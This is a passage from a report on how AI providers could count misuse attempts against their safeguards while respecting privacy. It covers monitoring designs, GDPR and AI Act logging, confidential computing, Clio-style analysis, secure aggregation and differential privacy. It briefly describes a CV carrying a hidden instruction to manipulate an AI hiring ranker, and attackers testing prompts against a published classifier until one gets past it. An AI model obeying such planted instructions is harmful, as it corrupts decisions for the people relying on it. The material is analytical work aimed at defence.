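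The quality of investigations will also vary. A large bank may have a team that reads every alert within a day, while a smaller firm may leave most of them unread. Some firms will also have reasons to dismiss an embarrassing alert as false. A company that confirms that its employee tried to build malware, for example, may have to tell a regulator or its clients. In the worst case, the customer is the attacker. OpenAI would still receive a signal and could restrict the account, but Anthropic's system would send the alert to the attacker, and Anthropic would have to rely on its checks of individual requests or on other information.

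The two companies also categorize misuse differently. OpenAI's announcement mostly describes behavior, such as probing safeguards repeatedly or disguising a threat as routine research. Anthropic's describes subjects, such as offensive cyber capabilities, along with stolen credentials. Someone who uses a stolen account to probe a model for hacking help could fit several of these descriptions. One company might record the case as credential theft and the other as a cyberattack, so a table comparing their totals would show a difference that came only from the labels.

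Software changes can cause false trends even within one company. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for systems of this type. If an update makes the classifier twice as sensitive, the number of alerts may jump overnight. Readers would need to know the date of the update to avoid mistaking the jump for a wave of attacks.

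### What customers would need to report

The most useful figures would come from customers, since they have both the text and the verdicts. OpenAI and Anthropic have not proposed that customers send in regular totals, so the description below of what customers would report is inferred from the problems with the two designs.

| What the customer would report | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Total requests, and how many of them the monitoring covered | Turning the count into a rate, and showing how much use went unmonitored |
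| Alerts by category and severity, using definitions shared by all providers | Comparing companies |
| How many alerts were real, false or not investigated | Removing false alarms |
| The number of requests and accounts in each real case | Counting both requests and campaigns |
| Dangerous requests found in a random sample of unflagged traffic | Estimating what the monitoring missed |
| Window length, sampling rate and dates of software changes | Separating changes in use from changes in measurement |
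| A reference number for each alert | Matching the provider's records and avoiding double counting |

The customer can do all of this without handing over a prompt. In an invented example, a bank sends two million requests in three months and receives 120 alerts. Its staff find that 30 are real and 70 are false, and leave 20 unchecked. If those 20 are similar to the rest, about six of them are real, which brings the total to about 36 campaigns, whereas the provider on its own would have reported 120.

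The sample of unflagged traffic would be the most laborious part. Suppose the 30 confirmed cases contain 600 dangerous requests, and the bank also reads 5,000 unflagged requests chosen at random and finds one more. One in 5,000 suggests about 400 missed requests among the two million. Leaving aside the 20 alerts that nobody investigated, the coverage of the count would be

600 ÷ (600 + 400) = 60%

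But finding one missed request is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the total number missed runs from about 10 to 2,200, so coverage could be anywhere from 21% to 98%. If the bank read 50,000 requests and found ten misses, the estimate would still be 60%, but the range would narrow to about 45% to 76%. Few companies would have people read that many requests. They could use a second classifier to pick out the most likely misses for people to read, but this would overlook anything that both classifiers miss.

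Both designs give customers some records to sample from. Anthropic's customers seem to have all their recent traffic in storage. OpenAI's customers have the exchanges that the sampling policy selected, which would work if the selection is random and OpenAI tells customers the rate. OpenAI's records expire after 30 days, so a bank would have to sample monthly, because by the end of a quarter it would have lost the first two months.

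OpenAI could check part of the return against the record of signals it already has. A customer that reported 80 alerts when OpenAI had recorded 120 would have to explain the difference. Anthropic could do the same for customers on its own platform if it counts Safety Cases. The provider couldn't check the verdicts this way, but an auditor could visit the customer and reread a random selection of closed cases. The customer would need to keep the text of those cases until the audit, which some firms' confidentiality rules may not allow.

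Many customers would also hesitate to report, for example, three confirmed cases of employees seeking help with cyberattacks. They might be more willing if providers used existing methods for adding up such figures without revealing any one company's number. Providers could also require the reports by contract. OpenAI already requires customers who use Private Safety Processing to set up storage and keep records for 30 days. A short table of totals would be a smaller burden, at least without the sampling.

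## Privacy law and confidential computing as limits on prompt logs

A provider that doesn't want to depend on its customers' reports could keep every prompt and count demands from its own logs. But in Europe, privacy law limits how much personal data it may keep and for how long. Some services also use confidential computing, which processes prompts inside protected hardware that even the operator can't look into. A provider can still count demands in both situations, because a total need not contain personal data. But it has to set up the count in advance, since it may have no prompts to go back to.

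### What the GDPR lets a provider keep

Prompts often contain personal data, such as a user's health problems or a colleague's name. In the EU, such prompts fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 5 lets a company collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars later uses incompatible with them (purpose limitation). The company may process only the data those purposes require (data minimisation), and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as they require it (storage limitation).

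Suppose a chatbot provider in Germany tells users that it stores prompts to detect misuse, and someone asks the chatbot for software that steals banking passwords. If a classifier flags the request, the provider can read it and close the account. It couldn't give the log to its advertising team. It could probably use the log to count demands on its AI safeguards, even if it never told users it would use their prompts for statistics, because Article 5 of the GDPR treats statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies certain privacy safeguards.

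How much text the provider may store depends on the misuse it is looking for. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, allows processing only where a company could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. The provider needs only the classifier's result to block a single request. But linking conversations that each look innocent, which is Anthropic's main reason for its 30-day rule, requires text that no classifier flagged.

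Article 5 does not set a number of days. If attacks typically unfold over weeks, the provider has a good case for keeping all prompts for 30 days, but a weak one for keeping them for five years in the hope of a better classifier. Keeping a flagged request is easier to justify, at least while an investigation or appeal is open. The provider can keep a count such as "312 cyberattack requests in May" forever, because it identifies nobody.

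Article 5 also requires companies to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. This rule arguably covers a false alarm attached to a named account, since it marks an innocent person as a suspect. A provider that follows up on such cases would also improve its demand count.

The provider must be able to show that it complies. Recital 49, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives it some support. As quoted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, the recital recognises network security as a legitimate interest and gives examples such as stopping unauthorised access and malicious code. Convert's *Recital 49 GDPR Network security for processing of personal data* reproduces the condition that the processing be "strictly necessary and proportionate". Monitoring for stolen customer credentials fits the recital well, but monitoring for people who want to make a pathogen fits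 it less well because the danger is not to anyone's network. The provider would probably have to justify that monitoring in another way.

EU law now also gives providers a reason to track some misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards in place. The preamble mentions refusal training, prompt guardrails and abuse detection as possible safeguards. It adds that providers who control access to their systems could follow and report misuse cases, in full compliance with privacy law. Lawmakers evidently think providers can track misuse and comply with privacy law, but have left providers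 to work out how much text that requires.

### Doctors and lawyers

Doctors and lawyers owe duties of confidence even where the GDPR does not apply. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a special agreement with any outside company that handles its patients' records. OpenAI offers such an agreement, which doesn't always require zero data retention. Customers who sign it can send patient data through eligible interfaces under Private Retention or Safety Retention, although OpenAI stores some text under both. Medical confidentiality therefore restricts who can hold a record and on what terms, but doesn't necessarily prevent a company from keeping one.

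Lawyers must also keep what their clients tell them confidential. Many countries protect these communications from disclosure in court, and a lawyer who shares them with outsiders can put that protection at risk. A law firm therefore has a strong reason to choose terms under which no one at the provider reads its prompts.

Toxicologists, defence lawyers and bank fraud teams probably set off more false alarms than the average user. For example, a toxicologist may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, and a defence lawyer may ask how the malware in a client's case worked.

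### Logs that the AI Act will require

The AI Act also requires records, but mostly of events. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The Act's high-risk categories include systems used in hiring and AI components of some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could misuse it.

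Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to rank them first. An input filter catches the instruction and rejects the file. The attempt is a demand on the filter, and because it could have distorted a hiring decision, it is probably the kind of event that Article 12 is meant to capture. The log might contain only the time, the filter's name and the category "manipulation". That is enough to count the demand, and the Act doesn't specifically require the system to store the CV.

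Article 12 requires systems to store input data in only one case. Certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces against a database, must log the input that led to a match, but they don't have to log the input for other searches. They must also log when each use started and ended, which database they searched and who verified the result.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, and both apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. If the employer runs the ranking system on its own servers, it may hold the only record of the rejected CV. The employer would then have to keep the record of the demand for six months, but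 the Act would not bring it to the developer's attention.

None of these logging duties apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For several years, two similar hiring systems could have different logging duties because one went on sale earlier.

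The amendment also gives new powers to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly. The Office can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, which could include prompts. But it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so such an order would not automatically produce a public statistic.

### A court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

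American courts can require a company to preserve the text itself. In May 2025, a federal court in New York issued a preservation order in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI had to keep and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

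The preservation order did not cover all customers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those affected as users of ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and of the API without a zero data retention agreement. The court clarified that ChatGPT Enterprise was excluded. Zero data retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their prompts and responses, and the order did not require it to start doing so.

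OpenAI's general duty to keep preserving logs ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had named, wherever those users were.

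OpenAI was therefore left with an unusually long record of consumer conversations from April to September 2025, excluding Europe. In October 2025, it said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. The data therefore can't be used for safety statistics, such as running a new classifier over it to count demands that earlier classifiers had missed.

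The publishers also obtained access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations after first demanding 1.4 billion. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes how the company removed or masked private information before complying and restricted what the Times could copy. OpenAI also reports that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in litigation.

Samples of this size would be very useful for estimating how common dangerous requests are. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such a request, a random sample of 20 million would include about 2,000, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% if reviewers could recognise every case. However, the parties obtained the conversations to argue about copyright, and the access rules reflect that purpose.

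Stanciuc (2026) reported in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* that the publishers had accused OpenAI of withholding datasets and ChatGPT logs, and had asked the judge to punish the company for hiding and destroying evidence. A company facing such demands may prefer to store less data, which would also leave less material for studying misuse.

### Why missing text can cluster by region

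Many companies want their data to stay in their own country or region, which is called data residency. OpenAI offers it in the United States, Europe and eight other places, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Outside the United States, a customer must first get approval for one of OpenAI's special abuse monitoring settings and sign a "Modified Retention amendment". In most regions the choices are Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention, which both keep prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring log. European customers can also use Private Retention or Safety Retention, under which OpenAI keeps some of the text.

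OpenAI's contracts set this condition, and the GDPR does not itself require it. If a French company uses OpenAI's default service without data residency, OpenAI still keeps its prompts in the log for up to 30 days. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many customers in a country choose residency, which costs 10% more for eligible models released since March 2026.

The effect on a regional comparison could be large. Suppose customers in the United States and Germany each send ten million requests in a month, and OpenAI's classifiers miss 100 dangerous requests in each country. Customers whose text OpenAI doesn't store send 10% of the American requests and 60% of the German ones. If OpenAI runs a better classifier over the stored text, it will find about 90 of the missed requests in the United States and 40 in Germany. Americans would appear to have made more than twice as many of these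 requests, even though the numbers were equal.

Dividing each figure by the share of traffic with stored text would correct the error in this example (90 ÷ 0.9 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both give 100). The correction works only if customers with residency resemble those without it. They probably don't, because banks, hospitals and government agencies have the strongest reasons to ask for residency.

Records of flags may be more complete than records of the flagged text. OpenAI's residency promise covers customer content but not "system data", which includes metadata and usage statistics that contain no customer content. If classifier results count as system data, OpenAI can collect them from all regions in one place. It would then have a worldwide count of flagged requests, but its ability to check those flags would vary by country.

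### A request to a confidential computing service

A contract or a law can require a company not to read prompts, but users have to trust the company to comply. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier. Apple, Google and Meta have all built services of this kind for some of their AI features, under the names Private Cloud Compute, Private AI Compute and Private Processing. The details differ, but a request typically goes through these steps:

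1. The user's phone asks for proof of what software the server is running. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker built in. This signed proof is an attestation.
2. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. If nothing matches, the phone doesn't send the request.
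3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the attested software can decrypt it. The operator's other machines pass it along without being able to read it.
4. The software decrypts the request inside the protected hardware and runs the model. It then encrypts the answer and sends it back to the phone.
5. The software deletes the request, the answer and the temporary keys.

Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to check what that software does. If the approved version secretly wrote every prompt to disk, the fingerprint would match and the phone would send the request anyway. Outside experts therefore need to be able to inspect the code, including the part that deletes the data.

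If the deletion works, the operator has no prompts to search later, and a court order to preserve existing logs would presumably have as little effect as one did on OpenAI's zero data retention customers. But unlike a request to a model that runs wholly on the user's phone, the request still passes through the operator's servers, where the operator could count it.

### Letting a total out

A safety classifier can run inside the protected hardware next to the model. When it flags a request, the software adds one to a counter before deleting the text. Once a day the software could release a total such as "cyberattack: 312", and outsiders could confirm from the code that nothing else leaves. A total that covers only a handful of users may still expose one of them, but adding noise can reduce that risk.

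The operator can count demands only if it built a counter into the service. On an ordinary server, an engineer who wants a new statistic can add a few lines of code and perhaps apply them to last month's logs. On a confidential service, the engineer has to write a new version of the software, have it approved and install it on the servers. The count starts on that day, and earlier demands cannot be counted. In the design that Apple published in 2024, for example, the servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. Apple could include a demand count among those metrics.

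Nobody can read the flagged requests afterwards, so the operator has to correct the total using error rates that it measured elsewhere, for instance on test prompts. Suppose the service handles ten million requests and the classifier flags 2,000. In tests, the classifier caught 80% of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless ones. It should therefore have raised about 1,000 false alarms, which leaves 1,000 real detections, and the estimated number of dangerous requests is

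(2,000 − 1,000) ÷ 0.8 = 1,250

The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate because dangerous requests are rare. If the classifier actually flags 0.015% of harmless requests, 1,500 of the flags are false alarms, and the estimate falls by half to 625. Test prompts may differ too much from real ones to show whether the rate is this high. Conversations shared by volunteers could help, although people planning an attack are unlikely to volunteer.

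A simple counter also can't recognise a campaign, because the service deletes each request before the next arrives. To link requests, the monitoring software has to store something between them, such as an encrypted record that only it can open. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps records for this purpose, which improves detection but gives users less privacy than immediate deletion would.

If the GDPR lets a company keep personal data only when it has no other reasonable way to achieve its purpose, a working confidential counter may also make it harder to justify storing prompts just to count them. The company could still argue that it needs the text to investigate attacks or find requests its classifier missed.

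### The case for private safeguards

In a 2026 talk for USENIX, a computing association, OpenAI's Tetali argued that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to user data. He rejects the common assumption that safety requires broad access to that data and that privacy means giving up useful safeguards. He also argues that these technologies offer guarantees outsiders can audit, which a written policy alone does not.

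The argument is convincing for automated checks, since a classifier works the same way whether or not an employee can see its input. It is weaker for work that currently depends on people reading conversations, and several of the difficulties Tetali lists concern that work, including appeals and incident investigations. A user who thinks a block was a mistake may have to supply the conversation, because the provider has no copy. After a serious attack, investigators might know that the classifier raised 40 flags that day but be unable to see what the attacker asked. A provider could build a way to release text in emergencies, but users would then have to trust the provider not to use it at other times.

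Tetali also lists trust boundaries, meaning which parts of the system users have to rely on. Attestation means users need to trust the operator's staff less, but they still depend on the chip maker and on whoever inspects the code. If the operator publishes the full classifier for inspection, attackers can test prompts on their own copy until one gets through. The operator could instead publish only the classifier's fingerprint, but outsiders would then know when the classifier changed without knowing what it flags.

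The remaining difficulties on his list are operational trade-offs and software updates. Engineers can't look at live requests to find out why a classifier has started misfiring, and they may have to wait for a review before installing a fix. But the review process can help anyone using the demand count, because each change to the software produces a new fingerprint. If the operator publishes the fingerprints with their dates, readers can check whether a sudden jump in demands coincided with an update.

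## Counting demands without reading prompts

A provider can count demands on its AI safeguards without anyone reading the prompts. An AI model can summarise conversations and report only how many fall into each group. Secure aggregation adds up reports from many people or companies without revealing any single report, and differential privacy adds random noise to a total so that it reveals very little about any one person. With a million people reporting, 100 demands can stay clearly visible if a central counter adds the noise, but can disappear if each person's device adds it. All three methods can count only the demands that somebody detected and reported.

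### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (2024), was the starting point for much of the later work. Its input is a sample of conversations with Claude. Suppose one of them is a request for software that steals banking passwords. Clio would handle it roughly as follows:

1. A small language model summarises the request, leaving out names and other private details.
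2. Software converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with summaries that have similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

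The output might include a line such as "write malware that steals passwords", followed by the number of conversations in that group. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of about 19,500 ordinary conversations into the right one of 20 categories, but only 84% of a similar number on harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. They think Claude's reluctance to engage with harmful material explains part of the drop. The 84% figure is more relevant to counting demands, though the test didn't include the harder task of finding a few dangerous requests among many harmless ones.

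In a privacy test, a model rated 5,000 real conversations. About 10% contained information that could identify a person or a specific group. That share fell to about 1.5% in the summaries, and the model found no such information in the final descriptions.

Anthropic's safety team removes some of Clio's privacy protections to use it for enforcement. It turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it. The team found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, even though none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules.

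Clio also helped find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often flagged harmless statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexual content. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. A provider that counts demands could use such comparisons to find types of request that it miscounts.

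### What followed Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Some groups of conversations described misuse. Anthropic shared most of these but withheld or edited those that described how users had got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, but a count of demands would need those cases because a safeguard failed in them.

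The pilot also showed that the results depend heavily on how a question is worded. Claude answers the researcher's question for every conversation, and nobody can read the conversations to notice the mistake if the question is poor. The teams first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) strongly advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how common different harms are. Claude tends to assume the worst when it describes them, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends fixed categories instead. To count demands, a provider could therefore record whether the user sought help with a cyberattack, a weapon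 or neither, and tally the answers. The open-ended groups would still help the provider notice types of misuse that its categories don't cover.

Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects privacy. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65% of artificial patient chats analysed by a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible in practice but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving researchers more access also gives attackers more opportunity, and that only a formal guarantee would be enough.

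In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a version of Clio with such a guarantee. It adds the noise needed for differential privacy when it forms the groups, measures their size and picks keywords to describe them. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone. Without the noise, the results covered 91% of the topics that an ordinary Clio-like system found in a public set of chats. Coverage fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of groups also dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The test could not show which topics disappeared, but a demand count would be much less useful if dangerous ones were among them.

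*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes another system, which Google uses in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript and uploads it to protected hardware that Google's staff can't look into. A language model there assigns the transcript to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system releases only the total for each topic, with noise added.

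The developer can change the question the model answers, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. Replacing the topics with categories of misuse would let the system count demands. The system's privacy guarantee depends on the hardware, though, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that it doesn't yet protect against leaks through indirect signs such as timing and memory use.

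### Adding up reports that nobody can see

Secure aggregation takes a number from each reporter rather than the conversations themselves. The reporter has already worked out this number, which might be a phone's count of blocked requests or a bank's count of confirmed misuse cases.

In the simplest version of the scheme in *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), two organisations each run a server and promise not to compare what they receive. All arithmetic in this example is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits.

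Suppose a phone has one demand to report. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 57, and sends it to the first server. It sends 44 to the second server, because 57 + 44 = 101, which leaves 1 after subtracting 100. These two numbers are called shares. A phone with nothing to report might also send 57 to the first server, but it would then send 43 to the second. Neither server can therefore tell from its own share whether the report was 0 or 1.

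Two more phones then send their shares, and each server adds up what it has received:

| Reporter | Demands | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 1 | 57 | 44 |
| Phone B | 0 | 23 | 77 |
| Phone C | 1 | 90 | 11 |
| Total modulo 100 | 2 | 70 | 32 |

The servers publish only their totals, 70 and 32. These add up to 102, which is 2 modulo 100, the correct number of demands. The method works with any number of phones as long as the true total stays below 100. A total of exactly 100 would look like 0, so real systems use a much larger modulus.

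If the two servers compare their shares, they can work out every report. One honest server is enough to prevent this, but either server could make the total wrong by publishing a false sum. The servers should also wait for enough reports before publishing a total, because a total from only one phone would reveal that phone's report. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes a design in which the servers share totals only after receiving a set number of reports.

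A faulty or malicious phone could also send shares of 30 when the only valid answers are 0 and 1. Prio's main innovation is a fast proof that the hidden number is within the allowed range, which the servers can check without learning the number. On five servers around the world, collecting data this way was 5.7 times slower than collecting it with no privacy protection. An older type of proof made it 267 times slower. But the proof can't show that a report is true, so a phone that reports a demand that never happened will still pass the check.

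Even a correct total can reveal one participant's figure. If a group of banks reported this way and all but one pooled their figures, those banks could subtract their combined figure from the total and learn the last bank's number. Prio adds no noise to prevent this, but an operator can combine it with differential privacy.

### How much noise a total needs

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. In the simplest form of the definition that Liu and colleagues use, every possible result must satisfy

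probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. With an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one person can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

Suppose one million people use an AI model on their phones. Each reports at most one demand, and 100 of them really have one to report. If everyone trusts a central counter, it can add up the true reports and then add a single random number to the total. It draws this number from a Laplace distribution, which makes values near zero the most likely. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise x with probability density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|) meets the limit. Its average is zero, so its variance is the average of x²:

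variance = ∫ x² (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|) dx = 2/ε²

standard deviation = √2/ε ≈ 1.4

The published number would be between 97 and 103 about 95% of the time. The noise would be just as small with a billion users, because it depends only on how much one person can change the total.

If people don't trust whoever is counting, their phones can add the noise. In randomised response, each phone sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. For an epsilon of 1, p is e/(1 + e), or about 73%. A "yes" from any one phone is weak evidence, because about 27% of the phones with nothing to report also send one.

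If there were no demands, the counter would expect 268,941 false yeses from the million phones. The 100 real demands raise the expected number by only 46, because some of those phones would have sent a yes anyway. To estimate the number of demands, the counter subtracts 268,941 from the number of yeses it receives and divides the result by 2p − 1, or about 0.46.

The number of yeses varies by chance, however, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), or about 443, where n is the number of phones. The same division then makes the error larger:

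standard error = √(np(1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1) = √(n·e^ε) ÷ (e^ε − 1) ≈ 960

The 100 real demands therefore cannot be distinguished from noise. An estimate of 1,000 would not be surprising even with no real demands, and it would take about 1,900 to reach two standard errors. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give an example with much stronger privacy, in which each of a million phones reverses its answer 49% of the time. Even if 10,000 of the phones have a particular app, whoever is counting will wrongly conclude about a third of the time that none do. Randomised response is better suited to measuring common behaviour than rare demands.

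Secure aggregation can avoid this problem. Each phone adds a little noise to its report before splitting it into shares. The combined noise is about as large as what a trusted counter would add, so the total is nearly as accurate as the counter's, but no server sees an individual report.

These calculations assume that each person reports at most one demand. If one person could report up to 400, as the attacker who sends 400 variants of a prompt might, the central counter would need 400 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 566. Limiting each person to one report avoids this, but the total is then the number of people who made a dangerous request rather than the number of requests. This is closer to the number of campaigns, although an attacker who uses several phones may still be counted more than once.

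A person's protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers each upload or each user. Cheu and colleagues write that Google's system protects each upload separately, while Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee applies to each user. Both can be true if each phone uploads only once in the period. Otherwise, someone with ten uploads could have protection as weak as an epsilon of 10. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), which proposes another alternative to Clio, notes that a user with several conversations can affect both how the system forms groups and the statistics for several groups.

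Publishing totals more frequently also weakens privacy or makes each total less accurate. Twelve monthly totals with an epsilon of 1 each could add up to an epsilon of 12 for someone who reports every month. To keep the whole year at 1, the counter could give each month an epsilon of one-twelfth, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to about 17. A monthly count of 100 would still be informative, but a count of ten would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

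### Which methods count AI misuse today

Anthropic has used Clio for AI safety since 2024, but it has published examples of the findings rather than a regular count. Google's published results from Recorder cover topics, not misuse.

The closest thing to a private safety count is a Google project for Android's SafetyCore, a service that runs classifiers on phones to protect users from unwanted content. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that developers want to know which threats the classifiers catch and how often they are right, without seeing the content. Each phone would send one encrypted message, and the server could decrypt only the total, with help from a small group of other phones. The total would include noise for differential privacy. The May 2026 announcement says that SafetyCore "will leverage" the system, so it may not have been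 in use at the time. The system would measure protection against unwanted content, not how often people ask a chatbot for something dangerous.

Secure aggregation has also been used for purposes unrelated to AI misuse. In 2020 the non-profit ISRG built a service based on Prio to measure how well Covid-19 exposure apps worked, and it has processed more than 12 billion reports. Its successor, Divvi Up, ran pilots with the Firefox browser. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed internet standard for this kind of service and was still a draft in July. An AI company could therefore adapt existing software to count demands, but it would still have to persuade others to report them.

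### Missing and false reports

A demand is counted only if someone runs a detector and sends in the result. Recorder uploads transcripts only from users who have turned on "Improve for everyone", and Anthropic excludes some customers with zero data retention from Clio even in its safety work. People who run models offline may send nothing. If half of the 100 people with a demand opt out, the trusted counter will publish a number close to 50. With so little noise, that figure would look precise even though it misses half of them. Doubling it would not be a reliable correction, because someone planning an attack has more reason than most to opt out.

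People can also forge reports. Someone with 1,000 fake phones could add 1,000 demands to the total, and Prio would accept them all as valid. Randomised response is even easier to manipulate. A phone that always answers yes adds about 1.6 demands to the estimate on average, because the counter corrects the estimate as if every phone followed the rules.

A company could instead report zero to protect its reputation. Secure aggregation hides each company's figure, so a provider such as OpenAI could no longer check that figure against its own record of alerts.

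The total also includes the classifier's errors, which can change it far more than the noise does. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the million people adds about 100 false alarms, while the trusted counter's noise typically changes the total by one or two.

### How rare demands disappear

The minimum group sizes that protect users can hide the most serious demands. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations contains a dangerous request. A sample of 250,000, like those in Anthropic's pilot, would contain about 25. If each group needed at least 50 conversations, a size that Annamalai and colleagues give as an example, a group containing all 25 would be too small to appear. Anthropic merges some small groups, so three requests for help with a pathogen might end up in a broader group whose title doesn't mention pathogens.

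The problem may get worse, because Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially in future studies. The Imperial College team linked one group in the pilot to a popular open-source project, and the higher minimum is meant to prevent such links. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Hiding a small number doesn't always keep it secret. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so a reader can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration. Cheu and colleagues point out that fake reports can push a small group over the minimum size required to show its count.

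Differential privacy can remove the need for a minimum size if the categories are fixed in advance. A provider could publish a noisy number for pathogens every month, whatever the true count. If the true count were three, the trusted counter's figure would usually be between zero and six, but a true count of zero could also produce a three. Readers would notice a rise to 30 but could easily miss the first few cases.

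When the system discovers categories from the data, it also has to hide the rarest ones, because a label that only one person's data could produce would identify that person. A 2026 USENIX talk on Google's system uses the example labels "reminder", "business meeting" and "alien encounter", and the system apparently would not release the last one. A new type of attack could go unreported for the same reason until enough people had tried it. To catch a single attempt to make a pathogen, a provider needs a separate alert that an authorised person can investigate.

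## Models running where the developer has no connection

All these counting methods need software that sends something out, even if only a number. A model on a private machine may send nothing, so its developer may never learn that it refused a dangerous request. Companies and commercial hosts that run open-weight models could record such refusals, but few rules require them to, and they have little reason to share the figures with the developer. The programs people use to run these models send technical statistics at most.

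### A refusal on a laptop

Suppose someone installs LM Studio, a desktop app for running AI models, downloads an open-weight model and asks it for software that steals banking passwords. The laptop then does the following:

1. The app loads the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from the disk into memory.
2. It splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers.
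3. The processor combines those numbers with the weights to work out how likely each possible next token is. The app picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.
4. The app shows the answer and saves the conversation on the laptop.

A model generates a refusal through the same steps as any other answer, and none of those steps needs an internet connection. Before release, the developer trained the model to refuse by adjusting its weights so that words like "I can't help with that" became likely after a request of this kind.

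LM Studio (2026) promises in its privacy policy that local messages and chat histories never leave the device. When a local model refuses a demand, the record stays on the user's laptop until the user deletes the chat, but the model's developer can't read it.

### Unrecorded demands and missing safeguards

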